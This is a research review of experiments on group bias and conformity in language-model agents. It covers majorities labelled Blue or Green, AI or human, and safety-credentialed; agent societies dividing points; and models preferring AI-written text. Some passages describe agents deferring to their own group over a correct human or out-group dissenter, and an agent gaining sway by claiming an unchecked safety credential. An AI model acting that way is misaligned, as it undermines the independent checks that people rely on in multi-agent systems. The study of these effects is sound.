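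The tribe coefficient can also be large when an agent trusts its in-group only slightly more than its out-group. Suppose an agent has no idea which of three answers is right. It thinks the in-group peer is right 71% of the time and the out-group peer 70%, and that each peer's errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers. When the peers disagree, Bayes' rule gives the in-group peer's answer a probability of 46% and the other's 44%. An agent that always picks the likelier answer will follow the in-group peer every time, so if both peers are always wrong, its tribe coefficient will be 100 points.

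#### Whether the experiments exclude this belief

Lei and colleagues assigned right and wrong answers without regard to resemblance, and Li and colleagues swapped them between personas, so peers who resembled an agent were no more reliable than other peers. The agents could not have known this, because they saw no record of past answers and never learned who had been right.

Li and colleagues argue that competence doesn't explain their results, since the personas were about equally accurate when they worked alone. This is fair for Gemini, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points across genders and trust by 10.8, but less so for GPT-4o, where accuracy varied by 5.0 points and trust by only 1.3. Their prompt also told each agent to mirror its persona's "knowledge and abilities", which suggests that personas differ in ability.

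Lei and colleagues have a different argument against a rational explanation. They gave GPT-4o statements that new information could strengthen or weaken but never settle, and the model still gave more weight to supporting information when it came from similar peers. They infer that the bias has nothing to do with reducing uncertainty, because these questions have no absolute truth. That doesn't follow, since one peer can still be a better judge than another of whether a piece of information supports a conclusion.

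Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether people should favour testimony from their own political side. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that doing so isn't always an intellectual vice. Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, agrees that it is generally a reasonable way to reach accurate beliefs, because people who share our interests have less reason to mislead us and may show more signs of competence. But Millar argues that people give shared allegiance too much weight and pass over better sources.

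This defence is weaker for the agents. A peer that gains nothing from a wrong answer to a physics question has no reason to mislead anyone, whatever its persona. The prompts in *Truth or Tribe* also introduce the peers as agents with personas, so a model could work out that the data scientist and the artist may be the same network. Trusting one of them more would probably be a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one.

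The content of an answer can also be evidence of how reliable its source is. According to *Knowledge through social networks*, someone who doesn't know a source's record can either assume some level of reliability or infer it from how plausible the claim is. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian models in which an implausible report lowers trust in its source.

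Suppose the agent that is 60% sure of T thinks each peer is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The chance that the in-group peer is an expert falls from 50% to 46% after that peer says F, and the chance that the out-group peer is an expert rises from 50% to 54% after that peer says T. An agent that still sides with the in-group peer must have started with a fairly firm belief that similar peers are more likely to be right.

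#### Labels and track records

Models seem to treat labels as signs of reliability. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) showed four models unanimous answers attributed to friends, experts or other language models. Each source was right half the time, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. Yet when nine sources gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed 36.5% of the time if the sources were labelled as experts and 16.0% if they were labelled as other language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

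In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. When the tested models changed their answers, they moved toward a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, but toward a friend 28% to 40%. The preference for a language model over a friend might be a kind of in-group favouritism, but if so, apparent expertise easily outweighed it. This result makes it more likely that the personas in *Truth or Tribe* influenced agents partly by suggesting who was competent.

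Researchers could test this by telling agents how reliable each peer is. If an agent knows that both peers are right 70% of the time, its confidence in T should stay at 60%. If its confidence falls to 47%, it is showing bias by treating the in-group peer as right 80% of the time. Some current models could handle such a test. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave models the rules governing a partner's performance and the costs of relying on or checking its work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 96.9% of 324 scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 58.3%.

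An agent may ignore its peers' past answers even when it can see them. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems where one peer had always been right and another always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles at test time. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but when the peers gave their reasoning, accuracy fell by at most 5.4 points and sometimes rose. The models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring the history. Researchers studying group bias would therefore need to check that their agents use the record at all before attributing the agents' mistakes to that bias.

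People can misjudge a source's accuracy even after seeing its track record. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had people classify shapes while they learned about four sources. Two usually shared the participant's politics and two usually didn't. In each pair, one source was right about the shapes 80% of the time and the other half the time. The participants, who expected a bonus for good performance, then repeatedly chose which of two sources to consult about new shapes.

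| Source | Share of choices | Rated competence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33% | 75 |
| Like-minded, guessing | 30% | 69 |
| Not like-minded, accurate | 24% | 63 |
| Not like-minded, guessing | 13% | 56 |

Participants consulted a guesser who shared their politics more often than an accurate source who didn't, and they rated the guesser as more competent. Their choices made some sense given that rating, but they had misjudged the sources' records. An agent that prefers similar peers could be making the same mistake, so researchers should record which peer it follows and also ask it how reliable it thinks each one is.

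## How group labels change the weight of a majority's answer

In *Truth or Tribe*, a peer with a similar persona could also seem more competent, which may have given the agents a reason to trust it. The Blue and Green experiment by Soffer and colleagues is a cleaner test of the effect of group membership alone, because a colour gives no hint of competence. The agent also faces a whole majority, whose agreement would normally be a good reason to reconsider its answer.

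### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. One was Asch's line-matching test, with each line drawn as a row of equals signs. Four tested knowledge of science and related subjects, and four required several steps of deduction.

The model first answered each question alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They showed it each of these questions again in a new context, along with the answers of seven "participants" who had all picked the same wrong option. Each participant was a line of text that gave a letter and no explanation. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to the participants' answer.

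One version of the prompt didn't mention groups. The others included a sentence stating which group the model belonged to and a label beside each answer giving that participant's group. The two groups were Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models.

| Division | No labels | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
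| AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The best-supported result is the gap between the last two columns. It averages 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 11.5, and is statistically significant for all three divisions. Within each division, the two prompts differ only in the participants' labels. When the researchers put the models in Group Green instead of Group Blue, no conformity rate changed by more than 0.6 points, so the particular colours didn't cause the gap.

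It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from favouring the in-group and how much from discounting the out-group, because that depends on the comparison with the unlabelled prompt. Without labels, the small model Llama 3.2 3B conformed 40.8% of the time, which accounts for about a quarter of the 13.3% average. No other model exceeded 16.9%. Llama's conformity fell with every kind of label, even in-group ones, so including it makes the in-group effect look smaller and probably makes the out-group effect look larger.

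Without that model, in-group majorities raised conformity by 3.8 to 4.6 points, depending on the division. With it, the average rise was 3.5 points. That result is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.02) because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.

The models chose the unanimous Greens' answer only 4.2% of the time, so they may have been ignoring the Greens altogether. Across the experiment, they chose an option that was neither correct nor the majority's in 4.4% of trials, which means answers sometimes changed without anyone arguing for the new one. The 4.2% may mostly reflect such changes. These trials can't show whether the models actively set themselves apart from the out-group, as Soffer and colleagues describe, because a model that already has the right answer can't move further from the wrong one.

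The researchers conclude that group identity affects models less than people, but they compare the models with the students who answered aloud in the study by Abrams and colleagues. The students who answered privately are a closer comparison, and the gap between the two majorities was only 7 points for them.

The models followed Blue majorities almost four times as often as Green ones, a gap of 12 points. By this standard, an arbitrary label affects models at least as much as a real field of study affects people, though the human figures are imprecise because they come from only fifty students.

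Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, and some of this conformity may be reasonable. The two smallest models got only 48% of the three-option line questions right when answering alone. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and an agent that is guessing should defer to seven peers who agree.

Larger models conformed less, mainly because they could solve more of the questions. On eight of the tasks, the four largest models conformed 7.1% of the time without labels, compared with 27.8% for the two smallest. The much stronger models of late 2026 may well conform even less, at least on questions like these.

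### Right for a bad reason

Models answered more accurately when the majority was labelled Green than when it had no label. But ignoring the Green majority could not reduce a model's accuracy, because the majority was always wrong and the researchers had kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own.

Outside the experiment, a model that rarely switches to the majority's answer could get more questions wrong. Suppose a model disagrees with a unanimous Green majority on 300 questions. The model is right on 100 of them and the Greens are right on the other 200. If the model switches to the Greens' answer 4% of the time, whoever is right, it gets 96 + 8 = 104 correct answers. If it switches 13% of the time, it gets 87 + 26 = 113. Switching less often protects the model when the majority is wrong, but in this example it leads to nine fewer correct answers.

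Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that the models were not checking the facts more carefully when the majority was Green. An experiment needs an out-group member who is right to find out whether a label harms an agent's judgment.

### A correct answer from the other group

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with an ally: the fourth of the seven participants gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, an ally removed most of the conformity. Without group labels, an ally made no difference to the models' average conformity (14.1%, compared with 13.3% without one). The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, but five of the smaller ones conformed more.

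Many of the models seem to have responded to how many votes each answer had. Among the six with 7 to 14 billion parameters, conformity was 10.4% with no ally, 13.5% with one and 11.5% with two. It then fell to 6.0% with three allies and 2.9% with four, when the right answer had a majority. The effect of an ally is one of Asch's best-known findings, so the lack of a drop with one or two allies is some evidence that the models weren't just reproducing accounts of his work from their training text.

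With group labels, an ally from the majority's group also made little difference, but an ally from the other group strengthened the effect of the labels.

| Division | In-group majority, no ally | In-group majority, out-group ally | Out-group majority, no ally | Out-group majority, in-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 22.5% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% |
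| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 21.6% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Average | 16.7% | 21.4% | 7.6% | 5.2% |

A correct answer from a Green made a Blue model more likely to adopt the Blues' wrong answer. The model adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when seven Blues gave it, and 22.5% of the time when six Blues gave it and one Green gave the right answer.

Simply ignoring Greens wouldn't produce this result. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model alone has odds of 20 to 1 on the right one, and each Blue who endorses an answer multiplies the odds on it by 1.5. Seven wrong Blues reduce the odds on the right answer to

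20 / 1.5⁷ ≈ 1.17, or 54%.

If a correct Green takes the place of one of the Blues and the model ignores the Green, the odds are

20 / 1.5⁶ ≈ 1.76, or 64%.

The model should do better even if it ignores the Green, because there is one fewer Blue on the wrong side. It does worse than before only if the Green's endorsement multiplies the odds by less than 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which would mean treating a Green's support for an answer as evidence against it.

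Another possibility is that the Green draws attention to the labels. When all seven participants are Blue, their colour doesn't distinguish them. A single Green among them makes the division easier to see, and the model may give the Blues more weight without treating the Green's support for an answer as a reason to reject it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the lone Green repeat the Blues' wrong answer. If conformity still rose, the Green's presence would be responsible, but if it fell, the model would probably be counting the Green's support against the answer.

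Either explanation implies a risk for systems that combine models from several companies. Suppose several Llama agents approve a faulty repair to a program and a GPT agent correctly objects. If labels show which model wrote each comment, the objection could make another Llama agent more likely to approve the repair.

Labels can also undermine the main reason for using several agents, which is that their mistakes may cancel out. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right

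0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. If two of them merely copy the third, the vote is right only 80% of the time. An agent that follows its own group adds a vote without adding evidence. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any other, so that labels can't influence the first round.

### When models explain their reasoning first

In all these trials, the models had to reply with only a letter. Soffer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a chain of thought.

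| Condition | Letter only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| In-group majority | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Out-group majority | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| In-group majority, correct out-group ally | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Out-group majority, correct in-group ally | 5.2% | 3.9% |

Reasoning halved conformity when participants had no group labels, and it reduced the effects of group membership. One likely explanation is that a model that works through a question adds its own argument to the context, which otherwise contains only the participants' answer letters. With reasoning, a correct ally from the out-group no longer did harm on average, though a small rise remained for Blue and Green (from 8.0% to 8.6%).

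Neither 8.1% nor 5.6% differs significantly from 6.7%, and Soffer and colleagues conclude that once a model reasons, it no longer matters who holds the wrong view. This conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant difference can still be real. For in-group majorities, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 2.8, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as the effect without reasoning.

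The researchers' tables also contain a more direct test, which compares in-group with out-group majorities. Models that reasoned followed in-group majorities 8.1% of the time and out-group majorities 5.6% of the time, a significant difference (p = 0.001). The differences for Blue and Green (8.0% and 4.8%) and for model families (8.1% and 4.7%) are also significant. Overall, models that reasoned still followed an in-group majority about 1.4 times as often as an out-group one, compared with 2.2 times when they replied with only a letter.

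Reasoning may also cause agents to miss some useful corrections, an effect this experiment couldn't detect. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu and others, which found that a chain of thought makes models less willing to accept a majority's answer even when it is correct.

The results without reasoning still matter in practice because companies often save money by limiting how much a model writes. A developer who turns off reasoning for this reason might bring back much of the group effect without noticing.

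### Safety credentials

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the groups with a credential, describing some participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems and the others as lacking that status. The prompt either told the model whether it had the credential itself or left its status unstated. The table shows conformity to a wrong majority when the models replied with only a letter, averaged over the two kinds of credential.

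| The model's own status | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Unstated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The middle row shows that the credential alone raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, while its absence lowered conformity to 6.2%. The models may have taken a safety audit as a general sign of quality, though it doesn't guarantee that a system knows any chemistry. They also couldn't check the credential, so an agent could gain influence in a system of such models simply by claiming one.

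The researchers write that a credential raised conformity about three times as much as an arbitrary in-group did. But their 10.3-point figure for the credential comes from models that had the credential themselves, so it includes the effect of sharing a group with the majority. The credential alone added 6.4 points, a little less than twice the 3.5 points for an arbitrary in-group.

Within each column, the participants' labels stay the same and only the model's own status changes, a control that *Truth or Tribe* lacked. A model without the credential followed an uncredentialed majority 11.8% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a model with the credential. These rates would be about equal if labels mattered only because they suggested which sources were reliable.

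Having the credential raised models' conformity to one kind of majority and lowered it to the other, so it did not make them more or less conformist in general. This is the study's best evidence that models respond to shared membership as well as to the apparent quality of a source.

The evidence is weaker for credentialed majorities, where the result depended on the credential's wording. Models followed a "safety-aligned" majority 23.0% of the time when they were described as aligned themselves and 14.9% when they weren't. With a "safety-audited" majority, the figures were 24.1% and 22.9%, so the model's own status hardly mattered. Even where membership has a clear effect, the model may just be giving more weight to answers whose label matches a phrase in its own instructions, rather than showing anything like loyalty.

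The credential experiment also makes loyalty a less likely explanation for the ally results. When a majority with the credential was wrong and one participant without it was right, conformity rose from 19.6% to 28.6%, even though the prompt hadn't put the model in either group. Among models with the credential, conformity reached 35.8%, the highest average rate in the study. Among models without it, conformity rose from 18.9% to 23.8%, even though the correct participant also lacked the credential.

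A distrusted dissenter can therefore make a trusted majority more convincing whatever group the model belongs to, and even if it belongs to none. The Green who answered correctly may have backfired in a similar way, with the model treating the Blues' colour as a sign that they could be trusted.

### When the in-group is AI

The division between AI and humans is likely to matter most in practice, because people increasingly work alongside agents. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when it was labelled as AI and 11.8% when it was labelled as human. That difference is significant, but the 11.8% isn't significantly lower than the 13.3% for unlabelled participants.

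The researchers suggest two reasons why models did not discount human majorities as they did Greens. Training may have taught models to take people's views seriously, or models may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human. If models do assume this, 13.3% is already roughly the rate for a human majority, and comparing it with 11.8% cannot show whether they trust humans less than AIs. The confidence interval for that comparison also includes a discount of up to 4.4 points.

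Human majorities weren't the most persuasive, so a general tendency to please people doesn't explain the results well. Soffer and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines for model behavior mostly cover whose instructions to follow. They don't specify how much weight a model should give another agent's answer when it disagrees with the model's own.

Models might adopt a wrong answer from a group of AIs more often when a lone human gives the right one. When six AI participants were wrong and one human was right, models adopted the wrong answer 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven were AIs. That increase is barely significant (p = 0.045), and when the models reasoned before answering, a correct human lowered conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%. The evidence that models disregard a lone human is therefore weak, and it applies mainly to models that answer without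 reasoning.

Whether human sources are friends or experts matters more than whether the sources are human. In their experiments with unanimous answers from friends, experts or other language models, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how these answers changed the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to "yes" and "no" on reading questions. When nine sources were all wrong, friends multiplied the odds on the wrong answer by about 10, language models by about 40, and experts by about 2,900. These multipliers, which are the ratios used in Bayes' rule, are converted from the average changes in log-odds.

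The prompts in that experiment didn't assign Llama to a group, so its preference for language models over friends could reflect a belief about who is good at reading questions.

#### Sharing points with humans

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, studied generosity instead of belief. They had 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini divide points between two other participants by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. When the recipients came from different groups, low columns favoured the agent's own group, high columns favoured the other group, and column 7 was roughly neutral. In the version with the largest losses, column 1 gave the in-group recipient 12 points and took 21 from the out-group recipient, while column 7 gave both nothing.

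The table shows the average column the agents chose when one recipient belonged to each group. When both belonged to the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 7.4.

| Cost of favouring the in-group | Other group described as agents | Other group described as humans | Described as humans, but agents told no real humans were present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group loses about twice what the in-group gains | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.53 |
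| Out-group loses about as much | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.38 |
| Out-group loses about half as much | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.16 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group over another group of agents, even when this destroyed more points than it gained. The favouritism vanished when the researchers described the other group as human. It returned at about a quarter of its original strength when the agents' profiles stated that the study was a simulation and that any mention of humans was only part of the scenario, but it faded over repeated trials.

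Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only while the models believe a real person is present. The results fit this explanation and suggest that an agent could treat people differently if it came to doubt they were real.

But the paper's title overstates the experiment's result. The agents did not favour their own group over participants they had no reason to think were simulated. Once they were told that the "humans" were simulated, they were in effect facing another group of agents, and they had already been shown to favour their own group over another group of agents. Their profiles also described them as boarding-school pupils, not AIs, so humans were an odd choice of out-group.

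The task may have encouraged favouritism as well. Each agent's prompt included a reminder that its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it, which gives group members a reason to support one another. One agent said it chose column 1 to support its own group member, which is a natural way to play a pupil in Group A. These choices are therefore poor evidence about whom the agents would believe on a question of fact.

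Agents may also form a group without an experimenter to define it. Soffer and colleagues make this point about a hacking incident in which OpenAI agents called themselves "the swarm". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

#### Preferring text that a model wrote

Language models can prefer AI-written text even when nothing identifies its author. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They presented the descriptions as separate options and asked the models which to recommend. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever option came first.

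Model-written text might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote each version. The table shows how often people and models preferred GPT-4's version.

| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Models and people differed most on products, where people usually preferred the human advertisement and models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. With text by the older GPT-3.5, models still chose the model-written product descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 29% for people. For films the rates were nearly the same, at 56% for models and 57% for people.

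Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants, not shoppers or film buyers. The human percentages are therefore rough, although the choice of participants is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for products. The models are also old, and newer ones may differ in both their writing and their preferences.

Laurito and colleagues describe this as discrimination against humans. If companies let models choose suppliers or screen applications, they argue, people may have to pay for AI writing help to get a fair hearing. That could happen whatever causes the models' preference for AI-written text, but the cause matters for the question of group identity. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the experiment never labelled the texts as human- or AI-written, so the preference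 may not depend on recognising that an AI wrote them.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. This suggests that the models shared a taste for a certain kind of prose rather than a loyalty to its writers, perhaps because they had learned from similar text.

Participants in the Soffer study of majorities answered only with letters, so their prose can't have influenced the models, while the models in Laurito's experiment on writing saw prose without labels. An agent that reviews other agents' work will often see a well-organised argument that is also labelled as coming from an AI. Its preference for AI sources could then be stronger than either experiment found, and removing the labels would eliminate only part of it.

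## Whether the cause is identity or imitation of observed behaviour

The Blue models in the Soffer experiment discounted Green answers after a one-sentence group assignment, without any record of how Blues or Greens had behaved. Agents in a working system often have such a record, and they may copy their group's past behaviour. Chen tried to separate the effects of the label and the record by running about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

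### Measuring the label and the history separately

Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group. The program logged each choice and the groups of the agents involved, so each agent finished with about thirty entries showing what it had given, what it had received and from whom.

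Each agent then made a series of separate choices between two candidates, one from each group. The prompts differed in whether they included the log and whether they showed the candidates' groups. Chen defined favouritism, F, as the points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the points given to the other, and took two differences:

label effect = F(labels, no history) − F(no labels, no history)

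history effect = F(labels, history) − F(labels, no history)

For example, an agent might split the points 5–5 with neither labels nor history, 7–3 with labels alone and 9–1 with both. Its favouritism, the gap between the two shares, would be 0, 4 and 8 points, so the label effect and the history effect would each be 4 points.

In one version of the task, as in earlier minimal group studies of models, the agent had to give away all ten points and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing. In the other version, the agent could keep points for itself, so favouring anyone left it with fewer.

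| Model | Label effect, no cost | Label effect, with cost | History effect, no cost | History effect, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
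| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. Adding a cost lowered this effect in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. With a cost, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 models and larger than the label effect.

Agents can show a small history effect in the costless task without having ignored the history. For gpt-5.6-terra, the two costless effects add up to 10, the highest possible score, so the history could add almost nothing. This explanation works less well for gpt-4.1-mini, whose two effects total only 6.65.

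#### How much of the change is arithmetic

An agent that keeps four of its ten points can favour its own group by at most six, which must account for some of the fall in the label effect. When Chen changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time, adding the option to keep points led the agent to keep about four and lowered the label effect to about 2.6. That gap means the agent split the remaining points roughly 4.3 to 1.7, although Chen describes them as divided almost evenly. The agent's own group therefore received 72% of the points given, compared with 81% under the costless prompt, where the gap was 6.23. The label's influence fell much less when measured as a share of the points given than when measured in points.

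The cost did stop the agents from making extreme splits. In the costless task, they gave all ten points to one candidate more than half the time. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing lowered this to 25%, and letting the agents keep points lowered it to zero. These extreme splits fit Chen's view that the costless task encourages a model to act out its membership.

The same arithmetic inflates the effect of history on favouritism. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With one, all but two of the models kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent first keeps six points and splits the other four 3–1. After ten rounds of play, it keeps none and splits all ten 7.5–2.5. It favours its own group in the same proportion both times, but its favouritism, measured as the gap in points, rises from 2 to 5. The figures therefore show clearly that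 history made the agents more generous, but less clearly how much more it made them favour their own group.

A bare label can also lead a model to refuse the task. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a 2026 study of classic psychology experiments, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide resources between fans of Klee and Kandinsky 14.4% of the time, and 23.8% of the time when the prompt named the original experiment. When the groups were formed by a coin flip, naming the experiment lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. How the model interprets the task evidently affects whether it refuses, as people who regard such effects as artefacts would expect.

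#### More rounds, new faces and different wording

The history effect grew with the number of rounds. It was near its maximum in gpt-5.6-terra after two rounds, while o3 was still becoming more partial after ten. The effect also extended to strangers. Chen added a log entry announcing two newcomers, one from each group, who had not yet interacted with anyone. In 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents with a history favoured the newcomer from their own group more than agents without one did.

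Wording made a large difference in the weaker models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect in gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10. In nine stronger models it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one log format, but every version still stated plainly who had given what to whom.

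### Taking the names away

Some agents went on favouring their own group when the prompt hid the candidates' labels. They could still look up each candidate's group by name in the log, so the favouritism may not have been a lasting attachment. Chen therefore gave the candidates new names that didn't appear in the log. With the new names and hidden labels, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When labels were visible, the new names changed almost nothing in 11 of them and shifted favouritism by at most 1.4 points in the rest.

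The test shows that the favouritism depended on recognising individuals. This doesn't count against identity as a cause, because even an agent that identifies strongly as Blue can't favour other Blues without some way of telling who they are. The result with visible labels is more useful because it shows that, once a history exists, the label is enough for the agent to favour people it doesn't recognise.

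### Rewriting the history

In the most important test, Chen replaced the agents' real logs with invented ones. In the first script, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split the points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, both groups favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group was stingy toward it and the outsider was generous. The last two scripts showed only part of the self-favouring history, one with the agent's own choices and the other with everyone else's. The table shows favouritism when giving had a cost and the candidates' labels were hidden.

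| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone shares evenly | Own group favours outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider | Only own past choices | Only others' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
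| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

In all eighteen models, favouritism was close to zero after an even-handed history and negative after a history of favouring outsiders. Greater generosity can't explain the reversal, since giving away more points would only enlarge an existing preference. An agent with a fixed loyalty to its group also wouldn't favour outsiders just because its fellow members had.

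When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider and the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. Showing labels in this test, however, moved gpt-4.1 from −1.6 to about +0.5, so it slightly favoured the insider who had treated it badly.

#### Conformity or repayment

Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, but agents that repay generosity would behave in much the same way. The logs also showed how others had treated the agent. If Blues favour Blues, a Blue agent has received more from Blues than from Golds, and if Blues favour Golds, it has received little from its own group. When poorer agents turned down a free offer to join another group, they often gave reciprocity as a reason, as in "members have consistently reciprocated my support."

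Repayment can't be the whole explanation. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured their own group by at least 4.5 points when the log contained only their own past choices, which gave them nothing to repay and no group behaviour to conform to. They may have been continuing a pattern, or behaving as the sort of character who had made those choices. A log in which Blues favour one another but have never given the agent anything would be a better test of conformity.

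#### Where the agents' words and points diverge

Chen also tested whether conformity could explain how agents react to betrayal. Two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along with them. Stated attachment to the group then turned negative in every OpenAI model. Apologies and returned points helped, but in 14 of the 15 models a public reprimand by the rest of the group restored attachment most. For gpt-5.6-terra, later favouritism toward the group was 2.3 with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand.

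Chen regards the reprimand as a signal of the group's norm, which the agent follows. A member who cared about belonging would also be glad to learn that the group disapproved of the betrayal, so the result fits both explanations. Chen also predicted that a prizewinner who shared the winnings would make agents more generous to the whole group, but this didn't happen.

After changing groups, agents gave more to strangers from their new group than to strangers from their old one in 14 of the 15 models. Yet agents in three models, including gpt-5.6-terra, usually said they still preferred the old group, so what an agent says about where it belongs doesn't reliably predict how it will treat people. The agents seem to have learned that members favour their own group and then applied this to whichever group they were in. They weren't just repeating "give to Blues". To imitate members' favouritism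 in this way, an agent has to use the cue that identifies its own group.

### Models that don't take sides

In the societies with real histories, gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It had started every game by sharing evenly, so its log contained only even splits to imitate. When scripted histories showed both groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points, which suggests that its even splits were imitation rather than a principled refusal to take sides. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

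Imitation also can't explain the first unequal choice, because an agent in the first round has nobody to imitate. In most of Chen's societies, the label presumably produced that choice. A small initial preference could then enter everyone's logs and grow. If a model ignored the label at the start, it would never create the history that later makes agents partial.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a more serious exception. It became generous to outsiders after watching its own group do the same, but hardly favoured its own group even when that was the established practice. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. An account based on character easily explains the result, since a fair-minded Assistant might copy generosity but not favouritism. But the evidence comes from one model, which Chen tested in only eight societies per condition.

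None of Chen's agents had a described personality, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would follow its persona or the group's record if the two conflicted.

### The case for a human-like group bias

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) attributes favouritism to group dynamics that models learn from human writing and that visible labels activate. Lee ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The agents' groups had invented names, Kappa and Tilon. In each turn, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, respond neutrally, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance.

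Agents treated the two groups alike when the prompts hid the partner's group, but with all six models they acted more warmly toward their own group when the prompts showed it. In one example, a Qwen agent had the same trust score, 0.50, for two partners, but it greeted the Tilon neutrally and complimented the Kappa, a member of its own group.

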